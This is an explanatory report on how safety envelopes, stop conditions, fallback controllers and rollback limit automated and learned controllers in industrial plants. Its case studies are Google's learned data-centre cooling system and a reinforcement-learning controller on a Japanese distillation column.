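# Safety envelopes, stop conditions and rollback for automated AI decision systems in physical infrastructure

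## Envelopes, stop conditions and rollback in industrial control

Software makes many of the routine decisions in physical infrastructure. It sets the cooling in data centres, the heat going into distillation columns and the output of power stations, often every few minutes and without a person approving each change. A wrong command can cause a flood, fire or blackout, so engineers limit the software in advance. Its *safety envelope* is the full set of limits on its actions and on the plant conditions in which it may act. A *stop condition* is a condition that, once met, ends the software's authority to act. *Rollback* means returning a controller, a configuration or the plant itself to an earlier acceptable state.

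Engineers developed envelopes, stop conditions and rollback for conventional automation, long before machine learning was used in industrial control. All three depend on information. A limit on the water level in a tank works only if the level reading is right and no unnoticed second pipe feeds the tank. *Incomplete context* is the absence of information about the plant or its surroundings that the envelope's limits depend on.

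### One control loop and the layers above it

A tank on a hill supplies a small town. Water enters through a valve, the town draws it from the bottom, and the top is open. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a *setpoint*, the target value, and sends a command to the valve. The valve changes the inflow, which changes the level, and the next reading starts the cycle again. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes control loops in general this way and uses "actuator" for the valve, breaker, switch or motor that does the physical work.

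The usual controller in such a loop is a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller. It computes its command $u$ from the error $e$, the gap between setpoint and measurement:

$$u = K_P\,e + K_I\int e\,dt + K_D\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The first term of a PID controller responds to the present error, the second to the error accumulated so far, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the controller by choosing a constant for each term. Most controllers in the chemical industry are of this type, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), and most chemical processes do without the third term. The formula works because most plants run close to a steady state, where a linear approximation of their behaviour is good enough. It steers the process towards a setpoint but includes no limits, such as the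 rim of the tank, so these have to be imposed separately.

Control loops can be nested, so that one loop produces the setpoint for another, and NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. On a single site, a supervisory computer sends setpoints to the local controllers. Where the equipment is scattered, as in a water network, a control centre polls the field sites (every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example) and sends new setpoints as needed. Optimisation happens at this supervisory level. For example, a program might raise the tank's setpoint at night, when electricity for pumping is cheap, and let the water level fall during the day. One established method is model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every sampling step, using a model of the plant to predict the effect of each choice of commands. The optimisation includes the plant's limits as constraints,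 so it takes account of the tank's rim, provided that the model and the measurements are good.

An operator supervises the software, watching the process on screens and changing setpoints and controller parameters. The operator can also put a loop into manual mode and give every command personally.

### The layers that protect the plant

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes normal operating limits from safe operating limits in *Control systems*, a guidance document for major-hazard sites. Ordinary control keeps the process within the normal limits, and separate protective functions act when it is at risk of leaving the safe limits. The margin between the two is meant to give the protective functions time to work.

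An alarm is usually the earliest of these protections. It is also the simplest form of *escalation*, the passing of a decision to a human operator. HSE does not put much weight on alarms. It typically assumes that, even in a well-designed system, the operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. Much of its advice on alarms is about limiting their number, since a plant in trouble can produce more than anyone can act on.

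An *interlock* is fixed logic that blocks or forces an action, without relying on the operator, when a measured value crosses a limit. (HSE uses the word only for logic that blocks an action, and calls logic that forces one a trip.) In the tank example, an interlock could shut the inflow valve when the water reaches a high-level mark, regardless of the controller's command.

For serious hazards, plants add a *safety instrumented system*, which has separate sensors, logic and valves or switches used only to bring the plant to a safe state. IEC (2003), an edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission's process industry standard for these systems, allows a sensor or valve to serve both ordinary control and the safety function only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. If the tank's control and safety systems share a level sensor that sticks at a low reading,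 the controller keeps filling the tank and the safety system does not respond to the resulting emergency. This is a *common-cause failure*, one fault that disables several protections at once. Adding identical spares does little against it. HSE calls duplicate control processors of the same design extremely vulnerable to such failures, and recommends different technologies, separate wiring and separate power supplies.

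The last barrier between a process and its surroundings is often hardware that needs no signal, such as a relief valve or bursting disc on a pressure vessel, or an overflow pipe on a tank. HSE's *Safety instrumented systems for the overpressure protection of pipeline risers* calls such devices self-acting, and covers plants where they are missing or may be inadequate by themselves in foreseeable circumstances. These devices still depend on assumptions about the process. The methods in HSE's *Relief systems / vent systems* apply where pressure rises over several seconds or longer, and only in those cases may the designer assume that a safety valve opens in time. Designers likewise size an overflow pipe for an assumed maximum inflow.

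### Limits on actions and limits on conditions

Suppose the engineers let the tank's controller open the inflow valve to anywhere between 10 and 70 percent, and move it by no more than 5 percentage points a minute. This is the *permitted action range*, the commands a controller may issue, including how fast they may change. In the early evening the town uses a lot of water, and an opening of 50 percent holds the level steady. At three in the morning almost nobody is drawing water, so the same opening makes the tank overflow, even though it is within the permitted range.

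No command broke a limit. The range limits only the valve opening, but whether the tank overflows also depends on demand, the starting level and how long the command lasts. Tightening the range does not solve this. Even at the minimum opening of 10 percent, the tank eventually overflows if the town draws no water, and a maximum low enough to prevent an overflow at night would leave the tank empty by evening. The limit on the valve's speed can make things worse. Engineers may have chosen it to prevent pressure surges in the pipes, but when the water is close to the rim, it delays the closing that would have prevented a spill.

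So an envelope also needs limits on the plant's condition. The *safe set* is the collection of acceptable conditions, here any water level above the outlet and below the rim. The *recoverable set* is the collection of conditions from which a *fallback controller* (a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the main one loses authority) can still keep the plant in the safe set. A stop condition has to act before the plant leaves the recoverable set, because acting at the edge of the safe set would be too late. If the water is a centimetre below the rim and the valve is wide open, the tank is still in the safe set, but water will keep arriving while the valve closes. The upper edge of the recoverable set is therefore some way below the rim, by a distance that engineers can calculate from the inflow and the speed of the valve.

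Some systems act before a stop is needed by using a *safety filter*, software that checks each proposed command and alters or replaces any that could lead out of the safe set. In the tank example, the filter would allow the 50 percent valve opening in the evening and reduce it at night. This requires a level reading and some estimate of demand, whereas a fixed range on the valve requires neither. Limits on conditions are therefore more precise than limits on actions, but more vulnerable to incomplete context.

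Measurement is the weak point here, since a limit on the level is in practice a limit on a reading. HSE gives the example of an instrument that infers the level from the back pressure of gas bubbling into the liquid. If the liquid's density changes, the reading shifts even though the level stays the same. Similarly, HSE wants a stirred reactor to monitor the agitator's torque rather than its shaft speed, because a shaft that has lost its blades keeps turning. Under a common wiring convention, sensors signal between 4 and 20 milliamps, so a current of zero immediately reveals a cut wire. But a sensor stuck at a plausible value passes that test, and engineers need a second measurement to expose it, preferably one that works on a different principle.

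### After the stop

When a stop condition ends the controller's authority, the tank's valve still needs a position. One response is to shut down by closing the inflow. That prevents an overflow from this valve, and the stored water can supply the town for some hours before its taps and hydrants run dry.

Another response is to hold the last command. If a radio link drops out for a few seconds, leaving the valve where it was is probably the least disruptive option. Leaving it there all night reproduces the overflow described above, so a held command needs a time limit.

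The remaining response is to continue under the fallback controller, perhaps a mechanical float that closes the valve as the water rises. This keeps the town supplied, but the float helps only if it takes over while the tank is still in the recoverable set. A fallback that reads the same broken sensor as the main controller offers little protection.

Process industry practice allows responses other than shutdown. When diagnostics find a dangerous fault in a safety function that has no redundancy, IEC in most cases lets the plant either go to a safe state or keep running during the repair. If it keeps running, temporary measures must reduce the risk by at least as much as the working safety system did, and the plant must go to the safe state if the repair takes longer than assumed. Kenexis, an engineering consultancy, goes a little further in its *Functional Safety Podcast*, arguing that after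 the protection itself fails, it is sometimes right to move to a new operating state instead of shutting down. For control systems generally, NIST recommends stepping down from full automation to an emergency mode with more operator involvement, then to manual operation.

The *safe state*, the condition to which engineers drive a system after a stop, depends on what the plant does. For a furnace it is usually fuel off. A spring can close the fuel valve when power or signal fails, so reaching the safe state requires no external supply. For a hospital's power supply, removing power is itself the hazard, so the safe state is energised, and reaching it requires a standby source that starts on demand. HSE calls such protective actions active and warns that they depend heavily on utilities such as electricity, air and cooling water, which the same event may disable.

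Reaching a safe state is harder still for a vehicle in traffic. Braking to a halt in a fast lane risks a collision, so the vehicle may have to keep driving until it reaches the roadside. IEC's definition of a safe state allows for both complications: a process may have to pass through intermediate safe states before the final one, and in some situations a safe state exists only as long as somebody or something keeps controlling the process.

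The right response can also change from hour to hour within one plant. Margetts (1987) described batch reactors in which a failure during filling means abandoning the sequence and setting the valves to their safe positions. During the active reaction, alarms first prompt the operator to intervene, and the reaction has to be stopped if it exceeds safe limits. Cutting the power at that stage could stop the cooling and stirring that keep the reaction from running away. IEC also asks designers to list states that are safe individually but dangerous in combination, such as several units venting to the same flare at once.

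### What rollback can restore

People use "rollback" for three different operations. Reverting the controller means restoring an earlier version of its program or trained model, or handing the loop back to the controller it replaced. Reverting a command or configuration means restoring earlier setpoints, tuning constants or alarm thresholds without changing the program. Restoring the physical plant means bringing the water, metal or chemicals back to an acceptable condition.

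Reverting software takes preparation in a plant, though it is often easy in an office. NIST points out that many industrial processes run continuously, that rebooting a component is usually not acceptable, and that operators must often plan outages days or weeks ahead. The plant also needs a saved copy of the software that is known to be good, along with its settings.

Reverting a command does not by itself return the plant to its earlier state. Suppose a faulty program opens the tank's valve from 30 to 60 percent for an hour before engineers reset it to 30. The hour's surplus water is still in the tank, and if a 30 percent opening only just balances demand, the level will stay high. Lowering it requires an opening below 30 percent, which is a new control action rather than a reversal. The controller's stored state can also cause trouble, because the integral term of a PID controller may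 still include error accumulated during the fault.

Restoring the plant may be impossible. The tank will drain back to its old level given time, but the water that overflowed and anything it washed away will not return. Reagents that have reacted stay reacted. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in robotics, where Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave a robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue. In such cases, the best remaining option is to find another acceptable state that the plant can still reach. A rollback plan that covers only software cannot help at that point, which is a good reason to set the stop condition to trigger early.

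### What a specification contains

A stop condition that only one engineer knows is of little use when that engineer is away. IEC lists what the written requirements for a safety instrumented system must contain, and much of the list applies to any automated controller. The core requirements for the tank might look like this.

| Entry | Example for the water tank |
|---|---|
| Measured quantities | Level, from two sensors that work on different principles; inflow; the age of each reading |
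| Limits | Range and speed of the valve; highest and lowest acceptable level; the level at which the controller loses authority |
| Maximum delay | Longest time from a high reading to a fully closed valve |
| Person to call | The duty operator, with a deadline after which the system acts without an answer |
| Fallback | A float valve that needs neither the main sensor nor the network |
| Handing authority back | A person finds the cause, confirms that the sensors agree, and resets the system |

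The delay is the entry designers can most easily get wrong, because it has to cover noticing the fault, deciding, and moving the valve. For protections that work continuously, IEC requires that detection and action together take less time than the hazard needs to develop. The current edition, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), ties the response of each safety function to the "process safety time", a term that Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* calls ambiguous and often misused. If an operator is involved, the delay also includes the minutes that person takes to read the screen.

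The conditions for returning control to the automated system deserve as much care as the conditions for stopping it. Under the IEC standard, a safety system that has put the process in a safe state normally keeps it there until someone initiates a reset, and HSE opposes trips that reset themselves without good justification. If the tank's interlock released as soon as the level dropped, a controller with a broken sensor would repeatedly refill the tank and trip the interlock, with nobody looking for the fault.

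The IEC list also includes entries that people may be tempted to skip. One is the highest tolerable rate of false trips, since staff come to distrust a system that stops the plant needlessly. Another is how operators will clear any override, because a bypass that a technician sets for a test and then forgets silently removes the protection. The list also covers the assumed causes of an emergency, the plant's modes of operation and the extremes of its environment. These last entries record the conditions on which the limits depend. They cannot include a cause that nobody thought of, but a later engineer can check them against the current state of the plant.

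### Where learned systems sit in 2026

Learned systems have mostly been added to this structure without replacing its lowest layer. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) still describes PID as the predominant form of basic control in chemical plants. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that many applications of reinforcement learning, in which software learns a control policy from trial and reward, aim to improve the PID controller while keeping it in place. For instance, McClement and colleagues trained an agent offline on a wide variety of simulated processes so that it could quickly tune the controllers of a new process. Bloor and colleagues built the PID structure into an agent's neural network.

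When a learned controller issues commands itself, researchers often add a check on those commands. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* describes one design in which a supervisory layer accepts a learned action only if it meets specified safety and stability conditions. Otherwise, a model predictive controller or a stabilising fallback takes over. In the terms used above, this design is a safety filter with a fallback controller.

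CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in six other countries, sorts uses of AI by their distance from the equipment. Predictive models typically work in the operational layers, from field devices up to site-wide supervision, on tasks such as spotting anomalies and forecasting maintenance. Large language models typically work in the business networks above, sometimes on data exported from the plant. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) moves an AI agent closer to the equipment, into the supervisory role behind a safety gate, but tests it on a benchmark rather than in a working plant. HSE, in guidance that cites a 1996 circular on the point, regards any learning system in direct control of a process as novel and in need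 of its own risk assessment, which still seems about right for language models.

A learned controller that only writes setpoints leaves the control loops below it and the separate safety instrumented system in place. This limits the damage it can do, but the safety case still has to cover it. HSE wants ordinary process control designed so that its failures do not trigger the protective system more often than that system's designers anticipated. An optimiser that saves money by keeping a tank fuller reduces the margin between the normal and safe operating limits. The interlock may then have to act more often than its designers assumed, even if every setpoint was within the permitted range.

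## Google's learned controller for cooling data centres and buildings

Google's cooling controller is a learned supervisory system that chooses setpoints for conventional control loops to carry out. In 2018 the company announced that the controller was running the cooling in several of its data centres without a person approving each change. Google later tested a similar controller in two commercial buildings with the equipment maker Trane, and the paper on those trials gives many details that the announcement left out.

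### From recommendations to direct control

Servers give off a lot of heat, and data centres remove it with pumps, chillers (large refrigeration machines) and cooling towers. The energy this takes depends on how the machines' settings combine. For example, running the cooling towers harder uses more power but sends colder water to the chillers, which then use less. The best combination of settings changes with the weather and the load, and fixed rules only approximate it.

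Google's first system recommended settings to human operators. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how engineers trained an ensemble, a group of neural networks that all predict the same quantity, on past readings from thousands of sensors. The ensemble predicted power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a building's total energy use to that of its computing equipment. Two further ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not take the plant past its operating limits. In a live test, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent.

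*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the system taught operators some better practices, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But the operators, who had been approving its recommendations and carrying them out, found that this took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

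Under direct control, however, operators no longer enter each setting by hand, so they can't refuse one that looks wrong before it takes effect. They have to notice the bad setting and step in, which is harder when good settings also look strange. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) describes how, during a tornado watch, the system changed the settings of a cooling plant in the US Midwest in a way that its operators found counterintuitive. Closer scrutiny showed that the settings were right for saving energy in those conditions. If surprising settings are often good, an operator's surprise is a poor reason to intervene, and safety depends more on the automatic protections.

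### One five-minute cycle

Every five minutes, software in the cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect temperatures and future energy use. The system calculates its confidence that each of the billions of possible combinations is a good action, and discards those with low confidence. From the rest, it selects the settings with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfy the safety constraints.

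The software then checks its choice against constraints the operators have defined and sends the command to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own constraints before carrying it out. The cycle starts again five minutes later with fresh readings, so a mediocre choice does not normally last long.

The local check does not rely on the cloud software being correct, so it could still reject a bad command that a bug in that software let through. However, Gamble and Gao do not say whether the two checks use separate sensors, and a common-cause failure could defeat both.

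### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms, two of which are limits. One, two-layer verification, is the pair of checks just described. The other, uncertainty estimation, removes low-confidence actions. Unlike an ordinary limit, it changes as the networks learn, so a setting the system rejects in its first month may become available later, once there is enough data about similar conditions.

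Three mechanisms work as stop conditions or support one. Continuous monitoring checks for violations of the safety constraints, and a violation ends the AI's control. Because this happens only after the plant has crossed a limit, the limit must be set where the plant can still recover. Human override lets operators leave AI control at any time, for any reason. Constant communication between the cloud and the plant is needed to stop in time, because without regular scheduled contact the plant's control system cannot distinguish a loss of contact from a controller that has no changes to make. The list does not specify how long contact must be lost before a handover.

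The other three cover what happens after a stop, and together they roll back the controller. The plant's earlier rules and heuristics remain in place as the fallback controller. After a violation, automatic failover puts the system into a "neutral state", a term Gamble and Gao do not define further. Smooth transfer prevents the settings from jumping at handover. None of these restores the plant itself, so if the water has become too warm, the plant needs enough spare cooling capacity for the old rules to bring the temperature down.

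### The cost of a narrow range

The controller improved cooling efficiency by about 12 percent at launch and by about 30 percent nine months later. Gamble and Gao measured efficiency in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling and compared it with the plants' performance before AI control. They attribute the growth in savings to training data, which increased from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million over the same period.

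Google confined the system to a narrower operating regime than it might have used, accepting smaller energy savings in return for safety and reliability, and planned to widen the boundaries as the technology matured. Gamble and Gao do not say how much more energy the system could have saved. The restriction makes sense because a network trained on past operation predicts best for settings close to those in its records, while some of the largest savings may come from settings that nobody has tried.

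*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes how engineers chose such a range for a separate Google controller, which regulated the air on a server floor by adjusting fans and water valves every 30 seconds. The controller started with almost no knowledge of the floor and learned by making random adjustments for a few hours. For safety, the team kept each fan and valve within a range taken from historical data and limited the size of each change. Where no such data existed, they suggested starting with a conservative range and gradually expanding it.

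Google also compared a model trained on three hours of random adjustments to the cooling settings with one trained on a week of ordinary operation. The second model had 56 times as much data but controlled the server floor less efficiently. The old controllers had kept conditions so steady that their records contained little information about the effect of changing a setting. In general, a controller confined to a narrow range of settings gathers no evidence about settings outside it, so more running time does not by itself justify widening the range. Engineers have to widen it in deliberate steps and watch the result.

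### Limits on commands and limits on readings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of how such a controller handles its limits. The team, from DeepMind, Google and Trane, tested a learned controller on a university chiller plant that served several campus buildings, and in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They describe its core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres, but the new controller had more equipment to control, and demand for cooling changed with the number of people in the buildings.

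Every five minutes, the controller read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, pump flows and the number of cooling towers in use. Ten neural networks of the same design, each with different random starting weights, predicted the energy use and the readings that the building managers wanted to limit. The team retrained these networks daily.

The controller had to respect 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. An *action constraint* limits the command itself. At one site, for instance, each chiller's temperature setting had to be between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C). Because a command's value is known before it is sent, the software can generate only commands that comply, so the constraint holds even if every prediction is wrong.

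An *observation constraint* is a limit on a future sensor reading, such as a maximum chilled water temperature over the next 15 minutes. The controller has to predict the reading because it depends on the weather, the building's occupants and the condition of the machines as well as on the command. Luo and colleagues say these constraints hold only if the prediction model is correct, and the building managers tolerated some small violations. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, find the same asymmetry in electricity grids, where restricting a controller's actions is straightforward but keeping the resulting state of the grid within bounds is the main difficulty.

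To allow for error, the controller adds a margin to each prediction. A candidate action passes only if

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the ten networks' predictions, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, $u$ is the limit, and $\alpha$ was 1 in the trials. The more the networks disagree, the further the average has to stay from the limit.

### One decision with invented numbers

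The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a chiller's setting must lie between 4 and 11 °C, and the water sent to the building must stay at or below 8.0 °C for the next 15 minutes. A warmer setting saves electricity. The controller evaluates three candidate settings.

| Chiller setting | Predicted highest water temperature | Standard deviation | Prediction plus margin | Predicted power | Result |
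|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.0 °C | Not calculated | Not calculated | Not calculated | Not calculated | Outside the permitted range |
| 7.5 °C | 7.7 °C | 0.4 °C | 8.1 °C | 380 kW | Rejected |
| 7.0 °C | 7.2 °C | 0.2 °C | 7.4 °C | 400 kW | Accepted |

The software never scores the 12-degree setting, because it breaks an action constraint. The 7.5-degree setting would probably have stayed within the limit, since the networks' average prediction is below it, but their individual predictions differ too much. To leave a margin for that uncertainty, the controller chooses 7.0 degrees and uses 20 kW more than it might have.

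A margin of one standard deviation is fairly thin. If the networks' disagreement matched their true error, and the errors were normally distributed, a candidate that only just passed would breach the limit about 16 percent of the time. An optimiser that saves energy by running warmer will often pick candidates that only just pass.

The real controller also took some risks on purpose. In 95 percent of decisions, it chose the candidate with the best predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In the other 5 percent, or about 14 decisions a day at one every five minutes, it favoured candidates whose predicted energy use was promising but uncertain, to learn from them. These exploratory actions had to pass the same constraints as the others, including the margin on predicted readings.

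### When no action passes

If the networks in the example had disagreed more about the 7.0-degree setting, with a standard deviation of 0.9 °C, its total would have been 8.1 °C and no candidate would have remained. Whenever no candidate remained, the trial system returned control to the building's existing rule-based controller, so low confidence served as a stop condition as well as a limit on individual actions.

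The same handover happened if the learned controller violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, or if either Trane or the Google team was uncomfortable with its recommendations and switched it off. A person at Trane then had to flip a switch before the AI could resume. This resembles the manual reset that the IEC standard normally requires of safety systems. The building management system also had its own safety checks and could modify a command before passing it to the equipment.

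An empty list of candidate actions was often a sign of a mistake in the constraints. The building managers had never had to write their limits as formulas, and one temperature limit depended on six other quantities, some of which changed over time. Limits that made sense individually could conflict and leave no permitted action. Luo and colleagues also found that the old controller sometimes took actions that the constraints prohibited for the new one, and they worked with Trane to relax those constraints. Such changes are probably unavoidable in a first deployment, but they mean that the trial ended with a different envelope from the one it started with.

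The team used hand-written rules to decide when to switch chillers on and off, because the networks' predictions did not reach far enough ahead. Chillers wear if they switch on and off too often, so each could do so no more than once in two hours. Before one was switched off, the others therefore had to be able to provide enough cooling for that long, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Short predictions were better suited to the other settings, which took effect within minutes.

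### Errors that the margin misses

The safety margin measures disagreement among the ten networks, so it can miss errors they share. All ten learned from the same sensors. If a sensor reads low, the networks can agree closely on a wrong prediction, and the margin shrinks when it should grow.

In an example that Luo and colleagues count as a success, the sensor inside a chiller at one site read 2 degrees Fahrenheit higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 degrees. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 degrees, which brought the main reading to exactly 45 and saved energy. But the difference alone does not establish which sensor was wrong. If the main sensor was faulty, the water was too warm even though the reading was within the limit. The learned correction can also become outdated. If a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor, the 47-degree setting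 may produce 47-degree water until the networks learn the new relationship.

The team also found simpler faults, which were sensors stuck at one value, physically implausible readings, and sensors that used different units from the constants in the constraints. A limit in the wrong units gives no protection, even though it looks correct in a list. Automatic checks caught many of these problems during operation, but the team discovered others only by watching the controller closely or after it had lost control of the plant.

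Early versions of the networks learned to predict from the state of the plant and ignore the proposed action, because the old controller had rarely varied its settings. Their average error was low, but they were useless for comparing actions. A constraint check built on such a network would either pass every candidate action or reject them all. The team then tested the networks against engineering knowledge, for example by checking whether the predicted energy use changed as expected when a second chiller switched off. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) builds this kind of knowledge into the model, for example by requiring that a greater heat load never lowers the predicted cooling power.

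### What the trials measured

The team ran the two controllers on alternate days so that both faced similar weather and weekly patterns of use. They discarded data from the two hours after each handover, when the previous controller still affected the plant, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Over three months at each site, the learned controller used about 9 percent less energy than the existing controller at one and 13 percent less at the other. The team had tuned the existing controllers beforehand, which made them harder to beat. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, because on hot, busy days the machines ran close to full capacity, which left less to optimise.

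This is reasonably good evidence about energy, even though the developers produced it themselves. The evidence about safety is weaker. Luo and colleagues report that, in one of the two trials, the learned controller satisfied its observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. This suggests that the savings did not come from ignoring the limits. But an average rate does not measure how severe the worst violation was, and some of the violations by both controllers occurred because the team had set limits too tight, which it later changed.

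Trials of this size would not reveal rare failures. Three months of alternate days is about 45 days of AI control per site, or 90 in total. Even if no serious failure had occurred in those 90 days, the true rate could still be one a month, by the usual statistical rule that $n$ days without one rule out only rates above about $3/n$ per day. The team also had no time to test its safeguards one by one, so it is not known which of them prevented violations.

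The 2018 announcement covers a longer period and larger plants, but it gives figures only for energy. Gamble and Gao state that the system was operating safely and dependably, but they do not report how often it violated a constraint, how often it handed control to the old rules, or how often an operator overrode it. Those counts would be better evidence of safety than the 30 percent energy saving.

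### Learned cooling control in 2025 and 2026

It is hard to tell from what Google has published how much of its cooling the system runs today. Google's page *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives an average power usage effectiveness of 1.09 for its data centres in 2025, but does not attribute any of that efficiency to learned control. For the wider industry, *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as still in its early stages. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites one of the exceptions, a controller trained on recorded data, with energy savings of 14 to 21 percent in a production data centre.

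These percentages are hard to compare. Google's 30 percent figure compares a plant with its own past performance, while the 9 and 13 percent figures compare two controllers on alternate days. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings may be a poor guide to what operators can achieve at their own sites, and notes that Google's 2016 figure is still the industry's best-known benchmark.

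Research has meanwhile given safety more weight. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reviews work in which a controller first learns to imitate existing practice, and a separate safety filter, in the sense used earlier, then corrects its unsafe actions. This approach reduced temperature violations far more than penalising them during training did, and still saved substantial power.

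Commercial use has also grown. Jim Gao, who co-wrote both Google announcements, later co-founded Phaidra, a company that sells learned control for data centres and other plants. It raised just over $50 million in October 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Phaidra raises $50M+ Series B to build AI agents* (2025). The investment research firm Sacra describes protections in Phaidra's system much like those on Google's list, including absolute limits, a manual override, and automatic return to the original controls if the network fails or sensors drift. In 2026 Phaidra reported tests with NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave in which its controller cut temperature overshoots by 75 to 80 percent during sudden load increases, compared with well-tuned PID control. Overshoot affects safety more directly than energy use does, but the result is a vendor's claim about its own product.

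Data-centre operators remain cautious about giving AI control. IEEE Spectrum reported on an Uptime Institute survey of more than 600 operators, in which one in three would trust AI to control data-centre equipment and only 14 percent would trust it to change equipment configurations. According to Techstrong IT, the share who believe AI improves efficiency fell from 58 percent in 2025 to 52 percent in 2026.

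Operators can build trust in a controller by giving it authority in stages. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes training in simulation with guardrails, then tests with real hardware, then a "shadow mode" in a working data centre, and finally a phased introduction. In shadow mode, the controller computes commands from live readings, but the software only logs them for comparison with the existing system's commands. This lets operators catch bad commands without risk to the plant, but it doesn't show how the plant would respond to an unfamiliar command, because the existing system is still in control.

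## A reinforcement-learning controller on a Japanese distillation column

A learned controller has operated two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber, and the controller comes from Yokogawa, a supplier of industrial control systems. The controller sets the valves directly, whereas Google's cooling system chooses setpoints for conventional loops to carry out. Almost all public information about the Yokkaichi controller comes from ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa.

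### Two valves that operators adjusted by hand

The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by separating it from other hydrocarbons. Heat turns part of the liquid into vapour, and the substances that boil more easily collect higher up the column. Some of these hydrocarbons have boiling points close to butadiene's, so small disturbances can spoil the separation. The column runs on waste heat, which the operators want to use as fully as possible, and steam, which is expensive.

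Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while capturing as much waste heat as possible. Sudden changes in air temperature from rain or snow could upset this balance. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* quotes plant staff who had tried and failed to automate the valves. They had used both the distributed control system (DCS), the network of controllers that runs the plant, and advanced process control, software that uses a model of the process to choose setpoints.

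Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, explained why the company chose this task at a Yokogawa conference in 2026, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The company looked for a process that still needed frequent manual action, had useful data and a clear control objective, and offered a real gain in stability, quality or energy use. It did not want to replace conventional control where it worked well.

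The choice probably also made the project safer. If people can run a process by adjusting it every 15 minutes, it is slow enough for them to watch what a new controller does. The plant's alarms and interlocks also already had to guard against operators' mistakes at these two valves.

### Learning on a simulated column

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. A *policy* is the rule that turns the plant's readings into valve positions, and "factorial" means the algorithm splits this rule into one part per valve. If two valves had 20 possible positions each, the algorithm would compare 40 individual positions instead of 400 combinations. "Dynamic policy programming" improves the policy in small steps by penalising any new version that differs greatly from the last one. The kernel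 method estimates how good a situation is from similar situations the algorithm has already encountered.

The algorithm did its trial and error on a simulator, which engineers generated from the plant's design information (Yokogawa, 2022). In each round of training, the algorithm chose valve positions, the simulator calculated the effect on the column, and a formula called the *reward function* scored the result. The algorithm then adjusted its policy to earn higher scores. In a statement published by Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara institute, calls the design of this formula the key to the method and recommends building knowledge of process control into it.

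The reward function has to balance a steady level and a pure product against the cost of steam. If it weights steam cost too heavily, the policy may learn to let the level drift. A large enough saving on steam can outweigh the penalty for drifting, so the reward can't replace a limit.

A simulator lets the algorithm practise near the limits of the equipment, where experiments on a real column would be too risky. But the policy also learns the simulator's errors. Design information describes the column as engineers intended it to work, but a sticking valve or a heat exchanger coated with deposits behaves differently. This is a common form of incomplete context, and the later stages of the project gave engineers several chances to notice such differences.

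### From recommendations to control

In the second stage, an engineering review, the team ran the policy on past operating data to check whether it was stable and how it responded to problems. The team then ran it on live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. According to Control Global, the team went back to training if the policy's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.

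Like shadow mode, this review could expose a foolish recommendation but could not show how the column would respond to it.

The third stage partly filled that gap. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. These settings now moved real valves, and the operators could watch how the column responded.

Operators' refusals also limited what could be learned at this stage. If operators tend to reject unfamiliar recommendations, those recommendations are first tested on the column when the AI controls it directly. Something like this may have happened at Yokkaichi. One member of staff told Yokogawa that during the first continuous run, operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of.

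In the fourth stage, the AI controlled the valves directly. Rule-based limits constrained its commands, and the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. The companies planned in advance how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned. Operators could switch it off and return to conventional operation.

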